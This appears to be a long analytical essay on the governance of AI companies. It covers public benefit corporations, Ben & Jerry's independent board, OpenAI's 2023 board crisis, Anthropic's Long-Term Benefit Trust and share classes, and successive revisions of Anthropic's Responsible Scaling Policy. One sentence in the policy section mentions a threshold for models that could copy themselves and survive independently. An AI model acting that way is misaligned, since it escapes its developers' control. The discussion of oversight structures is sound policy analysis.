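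Whether the certificate is a costly signal depends on how it affects a company's growth, which researchers disagree about. Parker, Branzei and colleagues (2019) studied short-term growth in *The Impact of B Lab Certification on Firm Growth*. According to Paelman and colleagues, they found that young and small companies grew more slowly in the year after certification, and attributed this to the distraction and disruption of the audit. Paelman and colleagues compared 129 certified European companies with 129 similar uncertified ones and found that certification increased sales growth, and that the effect strengthened over the following years.

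Both could be right, since the audit takes effort immediately while customers take time to notice the label. But a certificate that eventually pays for itself is weak evidence of a company's motives, because a patient company that cared only about profit would want it too. It would be even weaker evidence for an AI developer, because B Lab's assessment was not designed to measure the risk of a catastrophe.

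### Investors, charters and missing reports

*The Future or Fancy* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) found that investors were willing to fund Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), although many lawyers had expected them to avoid the form when it was new. Between 2013 and 2019, 295 Delaware PBCs raised more than $2.5 billion in 707 funding rounds, and the largest backers were mostly conventional, profit-seeking firms such as Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz. However, the median later-stage round was $5 million for a PBC, compared with $21 million for other companies.

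PBCs that sold to consumers raised an average of about $13.7 million, roughly twice the average for other PBCs. This would fit what critics call purpose washing, in which a company adopts a social mission to impress customers. However, the online insurer Lemonade raised $480 million. It probably counts as a consumer company, and if so, leaving it out lowers the average to $8.7 million and removes most of the gap. Dorff and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether the gap reflects purpose washing or a real commercial advantage.

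*Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) uses much more data, covering every PBC registered in Delaware up to the end of 2024. Of the PBCs founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other start-ups. The difference was 2.9 percentage points after controlling for founding year, industry and state, and excluding companies that converted later. Unlike Dorff and colleagues, Chen and Mezzanotti found that PBCs and comparable companies received investments of similar size.

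Chen and Mezzanotti think the public benefit corporation (PBC) form helps founders with a mission find investors who share it. Funds with stated social aims were more likely to back PBCs. Investment in local PBCs fell in states that barred public pension funds from considering social goals, which should not have happened if the form were simply good for business. New registrations peaked at about 700 in 2020, then declined as investors lost enthusiasm for social causes.

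If they are right, a PBC's freedom to forgo profit depends partly on having chosen its investors. A company gives up that choice when it lists its shares, because anyone can then buy them. Chen and Mezzanotti also found that nearly 80% of the venture-backed companies that converted did so after their first venture investment, although such investors can usually veto a conversion. The investors may have welcomed the mission or expected it to cost them nothing.

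The charters of public benefit corporations (PBCs) suggest that a company could often meet its stated purpose without changing what it does. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon read the charters of 13 PBCs, including all three then publicly traded and the ten private ones with the most venture capital. Lemonade's purpose was to become "the world's most loved insurance company". Vital Farms, which sells eggs and butter, promised among other things to bring joy to its customers. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon considered only MPOWER's purpose measurable. MPOWER, a student lender, committed to lending to students from low-income backgrounds.

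Anthropic's commitment to developing AI responsibly would fail the same test. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its own success.

Public reports could make up for a vague charter, but studies have found that most benefit corporations don't produce them. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, looked for reports from 100 active benefit corporations in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia, where the law required them to publish one or supply it on request. He had guessed that between 30% and 60% would comply, but only eight had a report. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon cite another researcher who found only one report on the websites of 697 Nevada benefit corporations. They also cite later studies in which compliance was mostly still well below 20%.

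Most of these companies were small and obscure, and some may have existed only on paper. A famous listed company would find it harder to ignore the duty. But outsiders cannot easily repeat Murray's test in Delaware, where companies need to send the report only to shareholders. B Lab objected to Delaware's rules for this reason.

### Companies under pressure

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, listed its shares in 2015 as a certified B Corp that intended to become a public benefit corporation. Its costs grew quickly, and in the third quarter of 2016 it lost $2.5 million on revenue of $88 million. Activist investors, who buy shares to press for changes, began to demand better results. The board replaced the chief executive and cut 8% of the staff, and Etsy later gave up its B Corp certification and its plan to convert.

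Fisch and Davidoff Solomon treat this as evidence that markets can easily overwhelm the PBC form, but the evidence is weaker than that because Etsy was never a PBC. B Lab's certification did not protect the company. PBC status might have helped directors who wanted to resist, but it would not have stopped shareholders from voting them out.

The French food group Danone adopted a legal status of this kind in June 2020, when its shareholders voted almost unanimously to make it an *entreprise à mission*. A company with this status writes social and environmental goals into its charter, and a committee monitors its progress. Investment funds soon criticised Danone's weak returns, and in March 2021 the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the change. Danone kept its mission status. The near-unanimous vote did not protect Faber's position, though investors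 might have turned against him regardless of its charter, because the pandemic had hurt the company's sales.

Veeva Systems is the closest precedent for a market leader voluntarily becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). It sells software to drug companies, listed its shares in 2013 as a conventional company, and already led its market when it became a PBC in 2021. Its charter commits it to making the industries it serves more productive and to creating good jobs. A profitable software company would pursue these goals anyway, so the conversion shows only that shareholders will accept the form from a successful company when they expect to give up little. How Veeva would behave if pursuing its purpose reduced its profits remains untested.

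Smaller listed PBCs have mostly spent little on their good works. Lemonade takes a fixed share of its customers' premiums, pays claims from the rest, and gives some of what is left to charities that the customers choose. It gave $631,000 in 2019, about 1% of its revenue. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon consider this modest, but the large corporations they compare it with gave about 1% of their profits, and Lemonade had never made a profit, so its giving was fairly generous. Its shares rose 139% on their first day of trading in 2020, so the charitable promise did not deter investors.

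Warby Parker gives away a pair of glasses for every pair it sells. Dorff and colleagues point out that this costs less than it seems, because the donated glasses are much cheaper than the ones it sells. The company did this before it became a public benefit corporation (PBC), so the legal form did not cause its generosity.

A company's mission can also outlast the business meant to carry it out. Allbirds, a shoe company that became a PBC in 2015 and promoted its use of natural materials, was worth $1.4 billion in 2018 and listed its shares in 2021. In April 2026 it sold its footwear brand and operations to another company, and the listed corporation continued without them, according to Heliocene's *Allbirds*.

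xAI is the only AI company known to have dropped its benefit corporation status, and it did so without telling the public. Elon Musk founded the company in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, it had to publish a yearly report on its public impact and have an outsider assess it. By May 2024 it had ended the status, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its mission.

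Hardly anyone noticed for at least a year that xAI had stopped being a public benefit corporation. In May 2025 Musk's lawyer was still describing it as one in court filings. Sam Altman made the same mistake that month when he named xAI, along with Anthropic, as a precedent for OpenAI's own conversion. The change came to light only after an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, found the filings in the state's records and CNBC reported them. A summary of that report on Dailymotion adds that xAI had never published an impact report. A private company with a dominant owner can evidently keep such a change quiet, whereas a listed company could not, because its shareholders would have to vote on it.

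### What permission is worth

These cases offer little guidance on what a PBC does when pursuing its mission would cost it billions. Only one PBC was listed on a stock exchange before 2020, according to the news site ImpactAlpha. About 20 were listed by October 2025, according to Empower's *OpenAI restructuring puts spotlight on public benefit corporations* (2025). All were much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. No court in the cases above forced a board to put the company's public benefit ahead of profit.

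Defenders of the benefit corporation reply that it was meant to free directors more than to compel them. *A Strong First Step* (2026) argues that boards that take the balancing duty seriously will consider all the good and bad effects of a decision, not only its effect on profit. Critics answer that directors of ordinary companies can already do this, since courts rarely second-guess a business decision if the board can give some long-term commercial reason for it. The critics are largely right about everyday choices, because an ordinary company can delay a product for safety and explain that a disaster would ruin it.

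The permission matters more when directors openly put something else ahead of shareholders' money. The controlling shareholders of craigslist, the classified advertising site, set up a defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, because they wanted to preserve the site's culture of public service. In 2010 a Delaware court struck it down, holding that directors of a for-profit corporation could not justify a policy that openly aimed not to maximise its economic value for shareholders. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon suggest that this ruling may have helped inspire the benefit corporation.

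Public benefit corporation (PBC) status matters most when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the effect on the public and refused. The founders of Ben & Jerry's similarly blamed directors' duties to shareholders for the company's sale to Unilever in 2000.

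Protection against lawsuits matters more to Anthropic than protection against takeovers, because hardly anyone could afford to buy a company of its size. If its directors held back a model and admitted that this would permanently reduce profits, shareholders would have little chance of winning in court. The same protection means that the directors cannot excuse keeping up with rivals by claiming that the law required it.

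Shareholders who lose in court can still vote, however. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon found that shareholders in a PBC have the same powers as those in any other Delaware company to elect and remove directors and approve a sale. Their trading also sets the share price, and a falling price hurts executives who receive much of their pay in stock. A board can therefore forgo profit only as long as the people who elect it allow, so the power to choose directors at Anthropic and OpenAI matters more than the fact that both are PBCs.

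## Who can overrule management: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic

Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic each tried to loosen shareholders' hold over the board by giving power to guardians of the company's mission. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) know of no other company that took investors' money while giving such power to guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with investors' interests from the start. Mission-driven bodies also control Bosch and Patagonia, but those companies have no outside investors. The foundation that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk has much the same interests as the company's other shareholders.

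Jesse Fried is a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter is a doctoral candidate there. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

### Guardians who do too much

Critics usually expect guardians to do too little. A company needs investors' money, its partners' goodwill and the loyalty of founders and staff who own shares, so guardians tend to give way when the mission becomes expensive. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen but add that guardians may also do too much. A company can reward a manager for raising profits, but nobody can measure "benefit to humanity" well enough to reward a guardian for it. If guardians also choose their own successors, nobody can dismiss them for bad judgement. They may pick a fight that costs investors a great deal and harms the guardians' own cause. Fried and Reiter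 call this outcome "double trouble" and the chance of it "Ben & Jerry's risk".

The risk depends on whether investors can remove the guardians. Investors could not remove them at Ben & Jerry's or OpenAI, and Fried and Reiter call those guardians fully insulated. Anthropic's guardians were only partly insulated when the paper appeared in May 2026, because a large enough majority of stockholders could dismiss them. Partly insulated guardians are less likely than fully insulated ones to cause a disaster, but more likely to do too little.

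Both companies with fully insulated guardians had a public crisis, but two cases are too few to estimate how often such guardians fail, and Ben & Jerry's had its guardians for two decades before its crisis. Finding double trouble also requires judging what would have happened if the guardians had not intervened, which is easier for an ice cream licence than for the safety of AI.

### Ben & Jerry's and the Israeli licence

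Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and gave it progressive as well as commercial aims. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. To secure the deal, Unilever accepted an independent 11-seat board. Unilever filled two seats, one with the chief executive. The other nine directors elected their own successors, and only they could remove one another.

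Under the agreement, Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, through whom it directed the staff. The independent directors were primarily responsible for the social mission and the "essential integrity" of the brand. They could block any licence or other use of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity.

For about 20 years the two sides kept their disputes private, and the directors sometimes got their way. The directors say Unilever dropped a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008 after they objected.

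The arrangement broke down over Avi Zinger, who had made and sold the ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders, and activists wanted the company to stop those sales. In 2020 the board resolved to end them, and an amendment removed the territories from Zinger's licence. He kept selling there, apparently because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live. On 19 July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive also promised that the company would stay in Israel in some other way. The independent directors had not wanted that promise, and they sent NBC their own statement.

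Customers who opposed the decision boycotted Unilever. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months, a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion. Seven American states sold pension holdings worth almost $1 billion in total. An activist investor intervened, and Unilever's chief executive resigned. A large company's shares can fall this far for many reasons, so the licence dispute probably explains only part of the loss.

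In 2022, before the licence ran out, Unilever gave Zinger the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. Sales would also have continued if the directors had done nothing, so continued sales alone do not prove that the directors' actions backfired. But Zinger had previously needed the company's consent to renew his licence. Once he no longer needed anyone's consent, the directors lost a power they could have used later.

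Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, so Ben & Jerry's independent directors could no longer harm the rest of Unilever. That December, according to a Reuters report that Fried and Reiter cite, Ben & Jerry's set term limits and ousted the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. The independent directors had been insulated only until a determined owner set out to change that, and most of them have since left.

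Commentators disagree about who was to blame. Fried and Reiter argue that the directors exceeded their authority, since the company's historical mission concerned matters such as sustainability and its charter described that mission as nonpartisan. If so, a more precise mandate might have prevented the crisis. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) puts more of the blame on the structure, which exposed the mission to a parent company with different motives and few checks on its power. The two explanations are compatible. The directors could decide whether a licence suited the brand, but Unilever employed the managers and paid the bills, and it found a way around the directors. A guardian with a veto over AI releases would have the same weakness if management controlled everything needed to get around the veto.

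### OpenAI's directors win the vote and lose the company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it set up a commercial arm to raise money, the nonprofit's directors kept control of it and continued to choose their own successors. In November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Former directors have since testified that he misled them.

Nobody could outvote the directors, but nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. If they had gone, the directors would have controlled a company with hardly any staff. The directors reversed the dismissal, and all but one of the original directors left. Some of the most safety-minded researchers later left, several of them to start companies that could compete with OpenAI.

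Fried told Gioino that the directors, who thought Altman could not be trusted to run OpenAI safely, had achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because he now runs it without them. They did lose their ability to restrain him. It is harder to say whether they made OpenAI less safe, because some of those researchers might have left anyway. And if Altman was misleading the directors, they could not have supervised him properly by staying quiet.

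The case counts strongly against the view that law and ownership decide these disputes. The people with power to overrule management used it openly, and lost to employees and a business partner who had no vote. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that calls employees paid in shares "superstakeholders", because they can be expected to care more about profit than about the mission. Loyalty to Altman and fear for their jobs may also have motivated the employees. The company's success had strengthened their position, since Microsoft would not have been ready to hire everyone from a smaller and less admired laboratory.

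When OpenAI's commercial arm became a PBC in October 2025, the nonprofit kept control under a new name, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that affect safety. Formally, these powers are greater than those of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects only a majority of the board and has no veto over releases. But nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board, so a veto would require mostly the same people to overrule a company they already direct. Fried adds that Altman selected the current board.

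OpenAI's investors still cannot remove its guardian, the foundation. Fried thinks the foundation's directors are hardly more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. He doesn't expect the current directors to do anything drastic, but he worries about their successors. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, but Fried considers the change unimportant because state attorneys general still require the foundation to focus on safety and security. This requirement gives public officials a say in OpenAI's governance that they do not have in Anthropic's. Fried suspects OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the terms if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

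### Anthropic's five kinds of share

OpenAI's oversight body came from its nonprofit origins, but Anthropic chose to create one. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust's aim as making directors balance stockholders' interests against the public's at "key junctures", when a decision's consequences would reach far beyond the company.

The trust was one part of the structure under which Anthropic listed its shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, describes five classes of common stock. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) uses the final prospectus to show how those classes divide the board's seven seats.

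| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | Nothing |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of the other three directors | Nothing |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | Nothing |
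| A | Public investors, founders, employees and others | General matters, with the remaining 49.9% of the votes | A full share of any dividends |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |

The percentages for Class F and Class A apply only to general votes, not to the trust's four seats, so the founders cannot elect the whole board. But they can outvote all the other shareholders on everything else, and Anthropic cannot dilute their 50.1% by issuing more stock. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which raises their combined share of the general vote somewhat.

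The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms. They choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Nasdaq would normally require such a committee to be independent but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls its board.

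The trust gained its majority slowly. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account by the trust's legal designers, explains that the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached certain fundraising targets. According to Zinner, the trust gained the right to elect four of seven directors in February 2026. One of those four seats needs an additional approval.

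The trust's right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board did not always give it one in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter in force before the listing, assigns four seats to the trust. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held three of them. Jay Kreps resigned from the fourth in May, and the trustees had still not filled it in early October. Narasimhan had joined only on 14 April, so if loops has assigned the seats correctly, four trust-elected directors served together for less than two months. The vacancy left the board split three to three, and the charter allowed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to break ties. For most of that year, the trust could not have outvoted the other directors if Amodei had sided with them.

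### Who can remove the trust

Before the listing, a large majority of stockholders could end the trust and remove its directors. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch", and Anthropic calls it a "failsafe". Gioino's June headline described a safety mission that Wall Street could veto.

The listing made that description outdated. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. NPR instead described the founders' necessary allies as voting shareholders, a group that includes many employees. In both accounts, the founders need allies but not the trustees' consent, and outside investors cannot remove the trust without the founders.

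Class E stock is probably related to this. It gives employees a vote on what *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) calls "specified protections", and the survival of the trust would be an obvious protection to include. In September, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that the employees' stock would break ties on some corporate issues.

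Before the listing, the trust could also give up its power voluntarily. A charter clause that loops found allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several other classes. The charter had no clause for overriding the trust, so loops inferred that the trust agreement contained one. Anthropic had not published that agreement by early October, so outsiders could not check how secure the trust was.

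The change in who can remove the trust weakens Fried and Reiter's case for Anthropic's design. They expected trustees to moderate their demands for fear of investors, who would lose money if the trustees went too far. Trustees now have more to fear from the founders, who run the company and whom the trust most needs to be able to overrule. The trust is now better protected against shareholders who want faster growth, but it depends on the goodwill of management and staff.

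Business partners may have influence without votes. After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owned 13.4%, all in shares that carry no ordinary vote. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers also have contracts that govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent on equipment. There is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic, but the contracts would matter more than the votes if a company delayed a model long enough to miss payments.

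### If the trustees wanted a release delayed

Suppose Anthropic's founders want to release a finished model next week, but the trustees want six more months of testing. The trustees cannot order a delay because, as Popular AI points out, they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the S-1. They have to work through the board. Assume that the three directors elected by general vote side with the founders, who control that vote.

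| The trust's four seats | Votes for delay | Votes for release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four directors want a delay | 4 | 3 | Delay |
| One of the four sides with the founders | 3 | 4 | Release |
| Three want a delay and one seat is empty | 3 | 3 | Release, if the chief executive still breaks ties |

Even the first result is uncertain. Gioino notes that before the listing, some board decisions needed more than a simple majority. If a delay were one of them, four votes might not be enough. The directors can also disagree with the trustees who elected them. Hastings co-founded Netflix and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and people with such careers may worry more than the trustees about losing six months to a competitor.

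If one director defects, the trustees can remove that person and elect someone else. But the founders plan to release the model in a week, and finding a new director could easily take longer, given that Kreps's seat was empty for months.

If none of the four directors gives in, the founders cannot use their Class F share to replace them. The founders can instead ask employees to help them overrule the trust, or they and their staff can threaten to leave. Such a threat requires no vote, and it was enough to restore Altman at OpenAI. In both cases the outcome depends on the employees, whose concern for safety may conflict with their financial interest as shareholders.

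A majority of the founders, which means four while all seven remain, decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot agree, its votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Ordinary shareholders, who normally cannot decide a vote, would therefore decide the election of a director if the founders deadlocked over it. A candidate who won 70% of the Class A votes would also receive 70% of the Class F votes, and so 70% of the total.

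Now suppose the founders want the six months of testing and the trustees want the model released at once, perhaps because hospitals or security teams could use it. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, can keep testing. To stop him, the four trust-elected directors would have to order a release and dismiss him if he refused. He and the other founders could then ask the employees for support, as before. Few boards would risk that to release a product sooner. Public shareholders might sell their stock in protest, but they could not outvote the founders.

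The founders can therefore hold back a model with little opposition, whereas the trustees can do so only if four directors hold firm and the employees do not intervene. Anthropic's structure protects restraint well only when the founders want it. The founders' power makes it easier for Amodei to keep the promise he made on the day of the listing, that commercial pressure would not hurry the company. If Anthropic does hurry, its founders will not be able to say that shareholders outvoted them.

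### Weak, untested or durable

An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, appeared when the trust elected only one of five directors. It objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. One commenter argued that pausing for months or years would amount to leaving the race, and that Google and Amazon would not have invested unless they had more power than the trust. Others replied that the investors might think a pause unlikely, or might have accepted a real chance of losing their money.

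The later share structure supports the replies, since the two companies have no ordinary vote despite together owning 28% of the stock. But it does not address the complaint that the trust has never been seen to overrule anyone. Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees built a career in AI safety, so in a technical dispute they might have to rely on the company's own researchers to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

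Fried replies that only a guardian whom others can remove is likely to last. He told Gioino that he expects such guardians to back off when investors strongly object, so they can push a company in a certain direction but not too far. Owners then have less reason to get rid of them the way Unilever did at Ben & Jerry's. He concedes that Anthropic's version is untested, and thinks other companies might copy it if it works for 10 or 15 years.

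The argument is persuasive for small disputes. To remove the trust, the founders would have to win over the employees and then explain themselves to customers and regulators. They would probably agree to three more weeks of testing rather than face that embarrassment. But if a delay threatened to cost $50 billion, the embarrassment would be about the same and might be worth bearing. The trust is therefore weakest in the kind of dispute it was designed for, and if it survives by giving way in those disputes, it may last a long time without preventing a catastrophe.

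Fried and Reiter doubt that even a strong guardian at one or two companies would do the public much good, because companies without guardians would rush to take the opportunities the others gave up. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports this when several developers are close together. The idea hasn't spread, either. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both left OpenAI to found AI companies, and neither gave a guardian power over investors. They would have been among the people most likely to join a race to the top in corporate governance if one were under way.

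### How success changed the guardians' power

The guardians at Ben & Jerry's owed their position to the company's commercial weakness, since its falling share price had attracted Unilever, the buyer that agreed to install them. Unilever's size later led to their defeat. According to Fried and Reiter, Unilever lost far more market value during the dispute than Ben & Jerry's was worth, so it had good reason to defeat the guardians even if the brand suffered.

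OpenAI's success weakened the directors who guard its mission, because it gave staff the option of working elsewhere. The company's growing need for money then led to a restructuring in which, Fried told Gioino, it settled for the best arrangement it could get given its constraints. Despite its success, OpenAI still answers to the state officials who supervise its nonprofit, and their approval may now protect its mission more than its directors do.

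Anthropic's success has strengthened its trust's position relative to investors. The trust gained board seats partly as the company raised money, and investors were so eager to buy shares that they accepted the company's warning in its S-1 that their votes would generally not affect any outcome. Founder control of this kind is common, so it is weak evidence of a commitment to safety. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. A trust that elects most of the board is much rarer, and founders who cared only about control would have had no reason to keep it.

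The same eagerness among investors also strengthened the founders' position against the trust. In September 2026, four months after investors had valued the company at $965 billion, the founders asked shareholders for 50.1% of the general vote. A less successful company would have found it harder to get investors to agree.

This balance will change when the founders leave. The Class F share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. The board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which will make it slow to replace. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. But Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, notes that the founders' extra voting power will pass to ordinary shareholders. If the power to help remove the trust passes with it, those shareholders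 may eventually get the veto that investors lost when Anthropic went public.

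## How Anthropic's safety commitments and conduct changed as it rose

Some early supporters remember Anthropic informally promising not to push the frontier of AI capability. The company also promised restraint in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which it has revised eight times.

### The disputed promise about the frontier

In March 2023 Anthropic published the essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, which said the company generally kept its research on AI capabilities private because it did not want to speed up their development. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but had used it for safety research instead of selling it. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The essay stated a preference for following other developers but did not promise that Anthropic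 would stay behind them.

Some people say Anthropic told them more in private than it said publicly. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly understood from Dario Amodei that the company would not launch a model that meaningfully advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. This became contentious in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than OpenAI's GPT-4 on common tests. Critics called the release a broken promise, but many Anthropic employees disagreed.

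Without a written text, nobody can settle whether Amodei described an intention, which he was free to revise, or made a promise. The remembered wording is also ambiguous, since a model can slightly outperform its rivals without "meaningfully" advancing anything. But Anthropic gave other investors the impression that it wanted to lead. In a fundraising document that TechCrunch obtained in 2023, the company planned a model ten times as capable as the best AI of the day and predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

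Anthropic now defends being in the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the race to the top works better for the leading company because it can pull others upward with more force. He concedes in a footnote that a company can also do this from behind, though less powerfully. He also admits that being ahead accelerates the field, and that Anthropic has made mistakes in handling this tension.

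Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, emphasizes that concession. If a developer can spread good practices from second place, it has less need to lead, and each advance it makes also pushes its rivals to race faster towards superintelligence. Anthropic's case therefore depends heavily on how much influence a firm would lose by coming second, and Amodei offers little evidence on this. His main example is recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Recruits could do this for any employer they admired, whether or not it had the best model, although a leader probably attracts more of them.

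### The pause commitment and its exceptions

Anthropic's staff pointed doubters to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). One longtime critic recalls more than a dozen conversations in which employees contrasted the policy with any vague assurances about the frontier. He says they told him that the policy bound the company in advance and that he should hold Anthropic to it.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. The wording was still strong two years later. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable.

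The commitment always had an exception for competitors, set out in a footnote that Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, in October 2024, widened it to any developer that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If a respectable competitor released a dangerous model with slightly weaker protections, Anthropic would still have had to pause under the 2023 version, but under the 2024 version it could lower its own safeguards, provided it also pressed the US government to act.

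Anthropic did not lead the market in October 2024, so leadership cannot explain this change, though the prospect of a close race can. Other revisions in the same version made the policy easier to comply with. Anthropic extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, and turned a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive independently into a "checkpoint" that would trigger more tests instead of stricter safeguards. It also added a threshold for AI that could speed up AI research.

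Anthropic (2026) acknowledges, in its log of the policy's history, that it had not fully complied with the first version. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. The delay itself was trivial, but Anthropic responded partly by extending the interval between tests, which is more significant. It argued that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones.

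The timing of version 2.2 is more awkward, because Anthropic relaxed a security requirement just before it had to meet it. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Its explanation was reasonable, since the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and few employees were capable of stealing the model. But eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

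The table sets the main changes beside the most recent valuation investors had given the company.

| Version | In force from | Valuation | Change most relevant to restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | About $4 billion | Pause if safeguards are not ready, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | About $18 billion | Exception extends to any rival without equivalent safeguards |
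| 2.2 | May 2025 | About $62 billion | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | $380 billion | Implied pause dropped, and the strictest safeguards become recommendations to the industry |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | $965 billion | Threshold for automated research excludes progress that is not speeding up |

Anthropic loosened its safety commitments as its value rose more than two hundredfold. Its models also became far more capable over the same period, which brought it closer to needing expensive safeguards, so the table cannot show that commercial success caused the loosening.

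### Why Anthropic dropped the implied pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The company still commits unilaterally to its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. But it now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, and does not promise to do so alone.

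Anthropic's official reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened.

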